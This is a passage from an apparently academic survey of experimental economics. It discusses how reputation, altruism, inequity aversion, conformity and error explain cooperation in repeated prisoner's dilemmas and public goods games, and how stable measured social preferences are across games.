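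Ana still cooperates in round 2. If Ben plays TFT, cooperating earns her 40 points and then 50 when she defects in round 3. If he is selfish, she earns 12 and then 25. The average total is 63.5. Defecting would earn her 75 points over the two rounds against TFT and 50 against a selfish Ben, an average of 62.5.

In round 1, a selfish Ben who cooperates can expect 40 + 50 + 25 = 115 points. If he defects, Ana learns that he is selfish and he gets only 50 + 25 + 25 = 100. Ana also does better by cooperating in round 1, with an expected total of 103.5 points instead of 100. An observer therefore can't tell from the first round whether Ben is selfish or plays TFT.

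In this short game, Ana's estimate has to be at least 13/28, or about 46 percent. In a longer game, a much lower estimate is enough. Suppose she cooperates until Ben defects and then defects for good. Compared with mutual defection, this gains 15 points in every round if he plays TFT and loses at most 13 points in total if he doesn't. The plan therefore beats mutual defection if at least eight rounds remain when the chance of TFT is 10 percent, or at least 86 rounds when it is 1 percent.

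Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with a defection has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With these payoffs and a 10 percent chance of TFT, their formula also rules out defection while more than 71 rounds remain in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. A 200-round game would then begin with at least 129 rounds of cooperation. They describe their limits as loose, and cooperation could last much longer.

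Ana doesn't need to have this doubt herself. If she knows Ben is selfish but he isn't sure that she knows, he still has a reason to imitate TFT, and she gains by pretending to be fooled.

In another version of the model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to defecting on a cooperator. Selfish players can then cooperate until the last few rounds, although defecting in every round is also an equilibrium. So a few people with social preferences, or just the belief that such people exist, could lead many selfish people to cooperate. Counting early cooperators would then greatly overstate how many people value cooperation for its own sake.

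Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) found that people learn to cooperate conditionally up to some round and then defect, and that the first defection comes earlier as they gain experience.

A decline in cooperation doesn't prove that the early cooperators were selfish. *Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) models people who like to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do the same, though how likely varies from person to person. When they play two rounds, some cooperate in the first to show that they are cooperative, and fewer cooperate in the second. The model also predicts more first-round cooperation when more of the money is at stake in the second round, because a good impression is then worth more. A selfish player building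 a reputation would have the same incentive.

### Conformity

People may also cooperate because they don't want to depart from what others do or approve of. One simple way to model this is to subtract k times the share of other people who would act differently. If a share m of the group cooperates, cooperating costs k(1− m) and defecting costs km. A player facing a cooperator then cooperates if

k(2m − 1) ≥ 10.

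k has to be at least 12.5 points if 90 percent of the group cooperates, and at least 50 if 60 percent does. If fewer than half cooperate, conformity makes the player more likely to defect. The same formula can represent approval if m is the share of people who think one should cooperate. The two versions predict different behavior in a group where most people approve of cooperating but few do it.

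*Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Chakraborty, 2023) models duty as a fixed bonus for cooperating, whatever anyone else does. A dutiful player with a bonus of 10 points behaves exactly like a conformist with k = 12.5 in a group where 90 percent cooperate. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change what the player believes about the group.

### Error

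A selfish player in a single round should always defect, so their only possible mistake is to cooperate. Under the logit rule with λ = 0.1, this player cooperates 27 percent of the time with a cooperator and 21 percent with a defector. Collecting more data doesn't make these mistakes cancel out, because they all raise the cooperation rate.

The same problem affects public goods games, where the selfish contribution is zero and mistakes can only raise it. In the earlier two-player example, each point contributed costs the player a quarter of a point. With λ = 1, selfish players who choose whole numbers from 0 to 20 would contribute 3.4 points on average. An experimenter can check for such mistakes by raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.5, so that each point contributed earns the player a quarter of a point. Selfish players should then give all 20 points, but mistakes at the same λ would lower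 their average to 16.6.

Each player's record also helps distinguish mistakes from deliberate cooperation. An overall cooperation rate of 27 percent could mean that everyone is selfish but cooperates by mistake 27 percent of the time, or that 27 percent of people always cooperate. A selfish player with that error rate has less than a one in 10,000 chance of cooperating in at least nine of ten single-round games.

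Logit errors by selfish players also can't explain cooperation rates above one half. In one of Chakraborty's treatments, when both participants had cooperated in the fourth round, they cooperated 93 percent of the time in the fifth and last round.

### Where the predictions part

Increasing the payoff from defecting doesn't necessarily separate the motives, because cooperation should become less common under every explanation. If T rises from 50 to 60, the minimum δ rises from 0.4 to 0.57, the minimum w from 0.36 to 0.71 and the minimum β from 0.26 to 0.42. The conformist needs twice the social pressure, and the logit error rate with a cooperator falls from 27 to 12 percent. The researcher therefore has to compare the sizes of the effects. *When is the Risk of Cooperation Worth Taking?* (2016) varied the payoff from mutual defection and found that efficiency, conditional cooperation, fear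 and greed all mattered, some of them only after controlling for the others.

Dividing every payoff by ten is more informative. It leaves the minimum values of δ, w and β unchanged, but the conformist now gives up only 1 point by cooperating with a cooperator. If λ stays the same, the error rate rises to nearly 48 percent.

The table shows what should happen to cooperation that depends on a single motive. In the second column, players meet a stranger every round and nobody learns what anyone did before. Anonymity means no one can connect a person with their choices, though partners still see each other's moves. The computer plays as a human partner would, and nobody receives its earnings.

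| Motive | Known last round | New partner every round | Anonymity | Computer partner | All payoffs divided by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish foresight | Ends | Ends | No change | No change | No change |
| Altruism | Continues if w is high enough for the player's beliefs | Continues if w is high enough for the player's beliefs | No change | Ends | No change |
| Inequity aversion | Continues if the player trusts the partner | Continues if the player trusts strangers | No change | Ends | No change |
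| Reciprocity | Continues if the partner still seems kind | Depends on how kind the player expects strangers to be | No change | Ends | Rises in Rabin's model |
| Conformity | Continues if most others cooperate | Continues within the same group | Falls if disapproval matters | Depends on whether the norm covers computers | Rises |
| Error | No change | No change | No change | No change | Rises toward one half |

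Defection in a known last round is weaker evidence of selfishness than it looks, because an altruistic or inequity-averse player may defect if they expect their partner to. Reuben and Suetens, in *Revisiting strategic versus non strategic cooperation*, dealt with this by letting one player choose a response to each of the partner's possible moves, separately for last and earlier rounds. A player who chooses to defect in the last round even if the partner cooperates can't be defecting out of distrust. With the payoffs used here, that player's w must be below 0.36 and their β below 0.26, unless they chose in error.

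## Experiments that separate the motives for cooperation

Researchers usually isolate a motive by comparing two versions of a game, where the motive can affect behavior in only one. They attribute the difference in behavior to that motive. This works only if the versions don't differ in any other way that affects behavior.

### Fixed partners and strangers

*Why Free Ride?* (Andreoni, 1988) tested whether people contribute to a public good to build a reputation. Seventy Michigan students played ten rounds in groups of five, with 50 tokens each per round. Students earned 1 cent for each token they kept, and each token they contributed earned every group member half a cent. Thirty students (the partners) stayed in the same group, while a computer moved the other 40 (the strangers) to new groups after every round. If reputation motivated contributions, partners should have contributed more than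 strangers until the last round, because only partners could build one.

| | Tokens given, round 1 | Tokens given, round 10 | Average, all rounds | Gave nothing in round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partners | 24.1 | 5.8 | 16.6 | 70% |
| Strangers | 25.4 | 12.2 | 20.7 | 43% |

Strangers gave more in every round. In the second of his two runs, Andreoni then unexpectedly announced ten more rounds, though he stopped after three. Partners returned to within 0.2 tokens of their first-round average. Strangers' contributions rose from 9.9 tokens to 14.5 but fell to 5.3 two rounds later. If contributions had fallen only because people learned that giving costs money, those of partners should not have recovered.

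Later experiments differed on whether partners or strangers give more. *Partners versus Strangers* (Andreoni and Croson, 2008) lists 13 comparisons. Partners gave more in five, strangers gave more in four, and four found no difference. The closest replication, *Partners and strangers revisited* (Croson, 1996), found that partners gave more, though the restart again affected them more than it affected strangers. In an experiment by Palfrey and Prisbrey, partners and strangers had the same estimated taste for giving, but strangers' choices were more erratic. Andreoni and Croson consider this the best explanation for the mixed results. They add that people seem to need to play several repeated games before they learn the value of a reputation.

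Even a consistent difference would not show that reputation alone caused it. A person who likes to match what others give may expect strangers to give less, and so give less to them. The strangers in the original experiment also met some people more than once, since each had a total of 40 encounters with only 19 others.

### Separate choices for the last round

Reuben and Suetens recruited 180 participants in Tilburg for *Revisiting strategic versus non strategic cooperation*. In a third of the pairs, second movers stated their responses separately for last and earlier rounds. The other pairs used simpler versions of the method, and cooperation did not differ significantly. The payoffs were T = 33, R = 22, P = 15 and S = 10. The continuation probability was 0.6, just below the 0.61 that selfish players would need to sustain cooperation.

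| Second mover's strategy | Share of strategies | Share of cooperative moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 44% | None |
| Reciprocate, but defect in the last round | 33% | 57% |
| Reciprocate in every round | 6% | 14% |
| Always cooperate | 5% | 17% |
| Other | 13% | 12% |

Most of the second movers' cooperation therefore depended on there being another round. Mutual cooperation was 33 percentage points lower in last rounds than in earlier ones. First movers who expected defection accounted for 19 points of this drop, and second movers who no longer had a reason to cooperate accounted for 14. Only 30 second movers used the full method, so the shares of the rarer strategies are very uncertain.

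Reuben and Suetens (2018), in *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, tested whether people who reciprocate and then defect are selfish and farsighted. They used a game in which this strategy always had a lower expected payoff than defecting immediately. A second round followed the first with probability one half. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 9, with R = 37 in one treatment and 30 in the other. With R = 37, a second mover who returned cooperation and then defected could expect at most 37 + 50/2 = 62 points, while one who defected immediately on the same first mover could expect at least 50 + 25/2 = 62.5. With R = 30, the shortfall was at least 7.5 points.

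The participants were 142 students, half of them second movers. In the last five of 15 repetitions, second movers still reciprocated and then defected 19 percent of the time when R was 37 and 6 percent when it was 30. They reciprocated in both rounds 14 percent of the time in both treatments. Reuben and Suetens suggest that some people who reciprocate and then defect may be applying a habit of building reputations that serves them well in everyday life. Mild inequity aversion could also explain this strategy. When R is 37, it is the best choice for a second mover who has a β between 0.03 and 0.31 and is sure that the first mover reciprocates. Defecting in the last round against someone who is sure to cooperate therefore doesn't show that a player cares only about money.

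### Removing the benefit to others

In *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments*, Andreoni (1995) removed the gains from cooperation to estimate how much of the giving in public goods games is a mistake. He assigned 40 students to each of three conditions, in groups of five that changed every round. In one condition, he paid students by their rank within the group, from 95 cents for the highest earnings in the game to 65 cents for the lowest. Giving nothing was still the best strategy, but contributions no longer increased the group's total pay. In a second condition, he showed students their rank but kept the game's usual payments.

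| Condition | Tokens contributed | Students contributing something |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary payment | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary payment, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Payment by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni counts subjects who contributed when paid by rank as confused. When he showed subjects their rank without paying them by it, a further 31 percentage points contributed, and he attributes this increase to kindness. The remaining contributions could be due to either kindness or confusion. By this method, kindness explains between 43 and 67 percent of decisions to contribute. Confusion explains at least 81 percent of these decisions in the first round but perhaps as little as 14 percent in the last.

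Showing students their rank nearly halved contributions, although the payoffs stayed the same. Seeing their rank may have helped them understand the game, or may have made them competitive. Payment by rank also misclassifies some people who are kind. One student who had already worked out the best strategy began giving away all his tokens and explained afterward that he wanted other people to have a chance.

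Houser and Kurzban, in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced the other group members with computers. Twenty Arizona students played in groups of four people, and 32 others each played with three computers. Before each choice, the researchers told these students how much the computers would contribute and that nothing they did could change it. The table gives the share of tokens contributed:

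| | Round 1 | Round 10 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| With people | 62% | 51% | 53% |
| With computers | 46% | 14% | 29% |
| Difference | 16 points | 37 points | 24 points |

Houser and Kurzban divide 28.6 by 52.8 percent and attribute 54 percent of contributions to confusion. They also conclude that declining confusion can explain the whole decline in giving. But subtracting giving in the computer groups from giving in the human groups implies that social motives more than doubled over ten rounds, which is hard to believe. The groups of people stayed together, so some of their giving may have been an attempt to build a reputation. Knowing the computers' contributions in advance may also have made the incentives clearer, in which case the comparison understates confusion in ordinary groups. On the other hand, some students may have given tokens to the computers to save the experimenters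 money or to avoid looking greedy.

### The claim that confusion explains most giving

In *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, Burton-Chellew and West argue that most people start public goods games uncertain or mistaken and then learn from their earnings to keep their money. They tested this on 237 published games. Contributions fell faster when players had more influence over their own payoffs, as their account predicts.

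The reason is that a player's earnings depend on other people's contributions as well as their own. Suppose that each of four players contributes independently, with the same variance, and that every point in the pot returns r points to each player. The correlation between a player's contribution and their earnings is then

−(1 − r) / √[(1 − r)² + 3r²].

This is −0.80 at r = 0.3, −0.50 at r = 0.5 and −0.19 at r = 0.75. A player who learns only from earnings should discover much sooner at r = 0.3 that contributing loses money. But contributing also costs more and helps the others less when r is low, so people who give out of kindness might become discouraged sooner too.

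*Payoff-based learning explains the decline in cooperation in public goods games* (2015) compares several behavioral rules and reports that trying to increase one's own income fits individuals best. Conditional cooperation disappeared when players received clearer information about the consequences of cooperating. In another experiment, participants contributed similar amounts whether or not they had been told that contributions benefit others. Experimenters have also found a restart effect among people who knew that the other players were computers, so the partners' recovery in Andreoni's experiment may not have been a social response.

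One reply is that many people keep giving after they understand the game. When Andreoni asked his 120 students which choices would earn the most, only two in each condition answered incorrectly, but 22 of the 40 students in the ordinary condition had contributed something in the last round. However, he asked these questions after the game, and they may have helped some students work out the answer. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West (2016) also found that people can pass the usual comprehension questions without understanding the game.

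A decline in giving doesn't require confusion either. Suppose everyone contributes 80 percent of what they expect the others to give, and expects the others to repeat the previous round's average. Contributions that start at 10 points will fall to 1.3 by round 10, even if everyone understood the incentives from the beginning. And if people contribute the same amount whether or not they know about the benefits to others, their motives could still differ, such as kindness when they know and experimentation when they don't.

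People also share money in dictator games, which are much harder to misunderstand. The evidence for confusion therefore shows that raw contributions in public goods games are a poor measure of social preferences, but not that people lack them.

### Contribution schedules

*Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) reports an experiment in which 44 students played a public goods game once, which ruled out reputation as a motive. They played in groups of four, with 20 points each, and each point in the pot returned 0.4 points to every member. The students first chose an ordinary contribution, then filled in a schedule stating how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The schedule determined the contribution of one randomly chosen member of each group, and the ordinary contribution counted for the other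 three, so the students had a reason to take both decisions seriously.

About half the students gave more when the others gave more. Another 30 percent gave nothing regardless of what the others gave, and 14 percent had hump-shaped schedules, which rose up to a point and then fell. Because the schedule specifies what the others give, pessimism about their contributions can't explain a low contribution.

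A rising schedule also rules out some preferences. A selfish person who understands the game should enter zero in every row. An altruist who puts a fixed weight w on each other member's payoff gives up 0.6 points per point contributed and adds 1.2 to the others' combined payoffs, so they should enter 20 in every row if w is above one half and zero if it is below. Reciprocity, conformity, and inequity aversion with β above 0.6 all fit a schedule that matches the others' contributions, as does the mistaken belief that matching earns the most money.

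To test for that mistake, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West also had people fill in schedules for games with computers. They found the same behavioral types as in games with people, and individuals' behavior was correlated across the two games. People who misunderstood how to maximize their income tended to contribute more. Because nobody can be unfair to a computer, these results are a serious problem for treating the schedule as a direct measure of preferences.

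But some people may match a computer's contributions out of a habit they learned with other people. A schedule with 21 rows may also suggest that answers should vary. Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), whom Reuben and Suetens cite, found that schedules predict what the same people later contribute in repeated play with changing groups. The answers are therefore not random, but a lasting misunderstanding would also predict later behavior. A researcher could compare each person's schedules for people and computers, and treat only the difference as possible evidence of social preferences.

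### Taking options and measured norms

Dictator games avoid most of this confusion but raise the question of what the dictator thinks is expected. List (2007), in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, gave dictators and recipients $5 each and gave dictators another $5 that they could share. In other treatments he also let dictators take money from the recipient:

| Dictator's options | Dictators who gave something |
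|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 71% |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 35% |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 10% |
| As above, but both people had earned their money | 6% |

A dictator who cared only about final payoffs and preferred giving $1 to giving nothing would not switch to giving nothing when taking became possible. They might switch to taking, unless they like each allocation less the further it is from their favorite. *Dictator Game Giving: Altruism or Artefact?* (Bardsley, 2008) also found that people gave less when they could take.

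People may give to avoid looking selfish, and keeping the extra $5 may look less selfish when they could have taken more. Alternatively, participants may infer from the options what the experiment is about, so a game that only allows giving encourages giving and one that also allows taking encourages taking. List's comparison can't separate these explanations. It also doesn't show that dictators have no concern for recipients, since many who could have taken money neither took nor gave, especially when both people had earned it.

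Krupka and Weber (2013), in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, measured the norms separately. They asked people who were not playing the game to rate how socially appropriate each action was, and paid them if their rating matched the most common one. Raters therefore had a reason to report what they thought others considered appropriate, rather than their own opinion. The researchers then added the average rating, N, to the utility of each action a:

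U(a) = V(own payoff) + γ × N(a),

where V is the value of the money and γ measures how much the player cares about acting appropriately. They estimated γ with a logit rule.

They applied this to two dictator games with the same possible payoffs. In one, the dictator started with $10 and the recipient with nothing. In the other, each started with $5, and the dictator could give or take up to $5. A dictator ended up with all $10 by giving nothing in the first game or taking the recipient's $5 in the second. Raters considered taking the $5 worse than giving nothing, and dictators left recipients with more money in the second game. No model based only on final payoffs can explain these differences.

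For example, suppose an even split is rated 1, and ending up with all $10 is rated −0.5 in the first game and −1 in the second. If V is the number of dollars, a dictator prefers an even split to $10 when γ is above 5/1.5 = 3.33 in the first game and above 5/2 = 2.5 in the second. Someone with γ = 3 would therefore end up with all $10 in the first game and split the money evenly in the second.

In a single dictator game, more generous actions usually get higher ratings, so a positive γ could reflect altruism. Comparing the two games reduces this problem, but raters may consider an action inappropriate because they think it is unkind. Dictators may then avoid it for the same reason, even if they don't care whether others would approve.

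### Asking players what they expect

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024) asked participants in finitely and indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemmas how likely their partner was to cooperate. The answers were generally accurate. The main errors were too much pessimism early in the indefinite game and too much optimism late in the finite one. The same history led to different beliefs in the two games, so participants were not simply expecting their partner to repeat past moves.

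To judge whether cooperation is a good response, a researcher also needs to know which strategy the player thinks the partner is using. Suppose that a participant in the game with R = 40 and δ = 3/4 expects cooperation in the first round with probability 40 percent, and thinks that anyone who opens with defection plays ALLD:

| If cooperative partners play | Expected points from GRIM | Expected points from ALLD |
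|---|---|---|
| GRIM | 116 | 110 |
| ALLC | 116 | 140 |

With the same first-round belief, cooperation is the better choice in the first row and defection is better in the second. Beliefs in later rounds can help tell these cases apart, because someone who has just defected will expect retaliation if they think the partner plays GRIM, but not if they think the partner plays ALLC.

Aoyagi and colleagues used the stated beliefs to estimate what each player believed about others' strategies. These beliefs varied a great deal between people and made their chosen strategies rational. Differences in expectations can therefore explain much of the variety in play without differences in social preferences. In an earlier version of the paper, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2021) also reported that participants tended to overestimate how many others used the same strategy as they did and underestimate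 how many used less cooperative ones.

That last result makes the direction of cause and effect less certain. A person may cooperate because they expect cooperation, or expect it because they cooperate and assume that others are like them. A strategy can also earn the most money given a player's beliefs even if the player has another motive. Asking people for their beliefs may make them think harder about their partner.

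### Dictator giving and repeated cooperation

Another way to test for altruism is to see whether people who give more in a dictator game also cooperate more in a repeated game. Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand (2014), in *Who Cooperates in Repeated Games*, did this using a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which chance sometimes changed the players' moves. Dictator giving was correlated with cooperation only when the game had no cooperative equilibrium. Neither inequity aversion nor a concern for total payoffs explained any of the common strategies better than a wish to earn money did. They concluded that long-term self-interest was the main motive for cooperation in repeated games.

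We would expect this pattern if social preferences matter mainly when selfish players have no reason to cooperate, so the missing correlation doesn't mean that the cooperators lacked altruism. It could also reflect poor measurement, because dictator giving depends on norms and the available options as well as on concern for the recipient. Dictator giving also doesn't measure the expectations that lead people to cooperate with a partner.

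## Whether estimated preferences hold from one game to another

If a preference is a lasting feature of a person, an estimate from one game should be useful in another. Suppose someone's choices in a dictator game imply a β of 0.4. Retest stability means that the same game gives a similar β months later. Correlation across games means that people with a higher β also tend to cooperate more in other games. Prediction is more demanding because it uses the value of β itself. Someone with a β of 0.4 should return a partner's cooperation in any game where doing so requires a β of only 0.3.

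Preference estimates from one game can correlate with those from another and still predict behavior there poorly. If everyone's estimated β were twice as high in dictator games as in other games, the dictator-game estimates would still rank people correctly but would predict too much cooperation in the other games.

### Retesting conditional cooperation

Volk, Thöni and Ruigrok (2012), in *Temporal stability and psychological foundations of cooperation preferences*, had 72 people fill in Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr's contribution schedule, then invited them back after two and a half months and again after five. The schedule specifies what the other players give, so a change in expectations shouldn't change the answers. The shares of each type were similar every time:

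| | Start | 2.5 months | 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 58% | 60% | 56% |
| Free riders | 25% | 19% | 19% |
| Others | 17% | 21% | 25% |

Individuals were less stable. About a third changed type from one test to the next, and more than half of the original free riders had changed by the second test. Of the 68 people who took all three tests, half stayed the same type throughout, compared with the 22 percent we would expect if types were random each time.

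Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect agreement. It was 0.37 between the first two tests, 0.46 between the last two, and 0.29 between the first and last, which were five months apart. The lower value over five months could mean that some people's preferences changed, but different amounts of noise in each test could produce the same pattern.

Another experiment suggests that much of the switching was noise. Muller and colleagues (2008), whom Volk and colleagues cite, tested 60 people five times within one session, and 67 percent kept their type from one game to the next, about the same as the 66 percent in the tests months apart. Agreement was higher between the two sessions of Bruhin and colleagues' experiment, with a kappa of about 0.59, perhaps because 117 choices measure a person's preferences better than one schedule does.

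Volk and colleagues also tried to predict each person's type in the last test. Guessing that everyone was a conditional cooperator was right 56 percent of the time, and repeating the person's previous type was right 69 percent. Their best statistical model, which added a personality score for agreeableness, was right 71 percent of the time, only one more correct prediction out of 68 than repeating the previous type.

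They note that they observe contribution strategies, not the preferences behind them. A person who misunderstands the game the same way every time will also look stable.

### Four games with the same people

Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010; journal version 2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, tested whether α and β carry over to different games. Their 72 participants, none of them economists, played four games, learned the results only at the end, and were then paid for one game chosen at random. Eleven gave answers that didn't imply a single α and β, which left 61.

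The researchers calculated α from each person's responses to every possible ultimatum offer, and β from choices between (20, 0) and equal splits, with all amounts in pounds. They then compared the model's predictions with what the same people did in four other decisions:

- **Ultimatum offers.** A proposer with β above 0.5 should offer half.
- **Contributions to a public good.** Two players had £10 each, and every pound contributed returned 70p to both. A player with β below 0.3 should give nothing.
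- **Returning cooperation.** In a sequential prisoner's dilemma with T = 17, R = 14, P = 10 and S = 7, the second mover gets 14 by cooperating with a cooperator and 17 − 10β by defecting, so they should defect if β is below 0.3.
- **Cooperating first.** A first mover who puts the chance of cooperation in return at p should cooperate if α is below (7p − 3)/(10(1 − p)). According to the measured βs, 41 of the 61 would return cooperation, which makes the cut-off 0.52.

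The table compares the number of people whose parameters predict each choice with the number who made it. The last two columns show whether they were the same people:

| Choice | Predicted for | People predicted | People who did it | Among those predicted | Among the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer half | β > 0.5 | 33 | 29 | 18 of 33 | 11 of 26 |
| Contribute nothing | β < 0.3 | 20 | 17 | 7 of 20 | 10 of 41 |
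| Cooperate first | α < 0.52 | 30 | 21 | 10 of 30 | 11 of 31 |
| Defect on a cooperator | β < 0.3 | 20 | 38 | 16 of 20 | 22 of 41 |

(The first row leaves out two people who offered more than half.)

In the first three rows, the predicted and actual totals don't differ significantly, but the parameters poorly predict which people made each choice. First movers with a low α were no more likely to cooperate than those with a high α. In the last row, the predicted total is far off, but people with a low β were more likely to defect (p = 0.055).

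The agreement in the totals is also weaker support for the model than it looks. A sample of 61 is too small to distinguish 21 cooperators from a predicted 30. The model allows people with a β below 0.5 to offer half, and people with a β above 0.3 to contribute nothing, depending on what they expect others to do. If participants had known the true distribution of α and β, the model predicts that all would have offered half and none would have contributed, but 44 contributed.

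When the researchers instead fitted one α and one β to everybody's choices, they estimated α at 0.91 and β at 0.38, close to the averages of 0.85 and 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution. But λ was only about 0.08 per pound, so people would choose the option worth £10 more just 68 percent of the time. This low λ reflects differences between people as well as mistakes. When measured individually, α and β had a correlation of −0.03, and 23 of the 61 participants had an α below their β, contrary to Fehr and Schmidt's assumption.

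### Which decisions go together

People's decisions were not random, however. The table gives the correlations of four decisions with α, β and the choice to return cooperation:

| | α | β | Returning cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum offer | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| Public goods contribution | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Cooperating first | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Returning cooperation | 0.19 | 0.34 | |

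A single yes-or-no choice about returning cooperation was more closely related to the other decisions than β was, even though β came from 21 choices. Of the 61 participants, 20 cooperated in all four decisions or in none, counting contributions of at least half as cooperative. We would expect about eight if the decisions were independent.

Some of these correlations may come from beliefs. People who would return cooperation may expect others to do so too, which gives them a reason to cooperate first. In a related experiment that also measured beliefs, Blanco and colleagues found that this was the main reason the two moves were correlated. Proposers who would reject a low offer may make higher offers because they expect others to reject low ones.

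Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand (2014) collected decisions from a much larger sample of more than 1,400 people and found that those who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others. The correlations were just as strong when the decisions were made an average of 124 days apart. They called this tendency the "cooperative phenotype". But cooperation was not correlated with willingness to punish people who broke a norm. This may help explain why α, which is estimated from decisions to reject offers, was unrelated to contributions in the four-game experiment.

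*Extending the cooperative phenotype* (2017) found that cooperation was positively correlated across games among more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. More cooperative people also tended to trust strangers and to judge moral dilemmas by rules about right and wrong actions. This general tendency to cooperate could therefore include optimism about others or a habit of following rules, as well as concern for other people's payoffs.

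These results are consistent with the four-game experiment. People who help in one game can be more likely to help in another even if no α or β predicts their choices in both. A positive correlation can also leave most of the variation between people unexplained. For example, a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9 percent of it.

### How measurement error lowers correlations

Noise makes measurements vary more between people without making the measurements from two games vary together. If the errors in the two games are independent, then

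observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability 1 × reliability 2),

where reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that reflects real differences between people. Two equally noisy measurements of the same thing will have a correlation equal to their reliability. If the true correlation between two preferences is 0.6 and both measurements have a reliability of 0.5, the observed correlation will be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

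In the four-game experiment, the correlation between β and contributions was 0.13. Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to that level only if both measures had reliabilities of about 0.22. But the sample was small, and the 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.4. If both reliabilities were 0.5, the true correlation could be from about −0.25 to 0.75. The experiment therefore shows that these measurements are poor predictors, but not that the underlying preferences are unrelated.

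Recruiting more people narrows this interval but doesn't remove the bias. The researcher can correct the bias by measuring both β and contributions twice for each person, then dividing the average correlation between a β and a contribution by the square root of the product of the two retest correlations. In the earlier example, this gives 0.3/√(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6, which is the true correlation.

Regression has the same problem and a similar remedy. Suppose that β has a true variance of 0.04 and a noise variance of 0.04, and that its covariance with contributions is 0.4. An ordinary regression divides 0.4 by the total variance, 0.08, and concludes that raising β by 0.1 raises contributions by half a point. The researcher can instead use the second measurement of β as an instrument for the first:

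slope = covariance(second β, contributions) / covariance(second β, first β).

The noise in the two measurements is unrelated, so the denominator is 0.04 and the estimated effect doubles to one point. Either measurement can serve as the instrument for the other. A method called obviously related instrumental variables combines both versions and adjusts the standard errors to account for each person appearing more than once.

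Noise can also make a trait that has no effect of its own look important. Suppose that cooperation depends only on β, and that agreeableness has a correlation of 0.5 with β. If the measured β has a reliability of 0.5, a regression that includes both will give agreeableness 29 percent of the effect that β really has. The personality score in the retest study may therefore have improved the predictions partly by making up for errors in measuring people's types.

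The correction works only if the two errors are independent. A person who misunderstands the game both times makes the same error twice, so the correction counts that error as a real preference. Retesting after several months has the opposite problem, because any real change in preferences is counted as noise.

### Noise, the wrong formula or context

Noise probably isn't the whole explanation for the low correlations between games. Suppose a single cooperative tendency lay behind every decision except rejecting offers, and the choice to return cooperation measured it with a reliability of 0.5. The correlation between ultimatum offers and contributions should then be about 0.49 × 0.41/0.5, or 0.40, but it was 0.19. The correlation between offers and first moves should be 0.42, but it was 0.13. With a reliability of 0.8, the expected correlations would fall to about 0.25 and 0.26, which are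 still too high, and a single yes-or-no choice probably isn't that reliable. With 61 people, this is only suggestive evidence that more than one motive was involved.

A different utility function might explain behavior across the games better, but some obvious changes would not help. Blanco and colleagues show that in a two-player game, adding a concern for the total payoff only changes the values of α and β. For example, someone with α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 who also puts a weight of 0.2 on the total behaves like someone with α = 0.21 and β = 0.36 and no such concern. A curved version of the function wouldn't help either, because the correlation tests used people's rankings on the parameters rather than the exact values.

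Adding reciprocity is more promising. A responder's estimated α may partly reflect anger at the proposer, but β estimated from a dictator game can't reflect gratitude, because the recipient has done nothing before the dictator chooses. Blanco and colleagues suggest that the inequity aversion model captures the effects of different motives in different games. The model can then fit aggregate behavior in each game but fail to predict an individual's behavior from one game to another, because someone with one strong motive may not have the others.

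Preferences may also depend on context. List found that fewer dictators give when they can also take. A person could behave consistently in each version of a game and still seem generous in one and selfish in the other.

To separate these explanations, researchers could have the same people repeat several games, then use their choices to predict what they do in a new one:

| Reason for low correlations | Repeats of the same game | Corrected correlation between games | Predictions in a new game |
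|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Disagree | High | Improve with more choices per person |
| Wrong formula | Agree | Low for the original parameters | Improve with a better formula |
| Context | Agree | Low | Succeed only if the new game is similar |

Predicting choices in a new game is a useful test because a researcher can always fit the games already played by adding terms to a formula. Blanco and colleagues concede that the distinction between unstable preferences and several specific motives may be a matter of taste. But the distinction matters in practice if one account predicts choices in the new game better than the other.

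The experiment should also measure beliefs. In the four-game experiment, β helped predict individuals' choices in only one decision, the second mover's choice of whether to return cooperation. The second mover already knew what the partner had done. The other three decisions depended on what participants expected others to do, so two people with the same α and β could reasonably have chosen differently.

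## Recovering payoffs from equilibrium play

Researchers can assume that players correctly predict each other's actions, rather than measure their expectations. Each player then does as well as possible given what the others actually do, which is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. Game theorists usually start with payoffs and look for equilibria, but in inverse game theory they start with behavior, assume it is an equilibrium, and look for payoffs that would make it one. An experimenter already knows how much money each outcome pays, so the unknown payoffs are the players' utilities, which may include concern for each other.

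### What an equilibrium reveals

Let x(a) be the probability that the row player chooses action a, y(b) the probability that the column player chooses b, and u(a, b) the row player's payoff. The row player has no reason to change if, for every alternative action a′,

Σ_a Σ_b x(a) × y(b) × u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b y(b) × u(a′, b).

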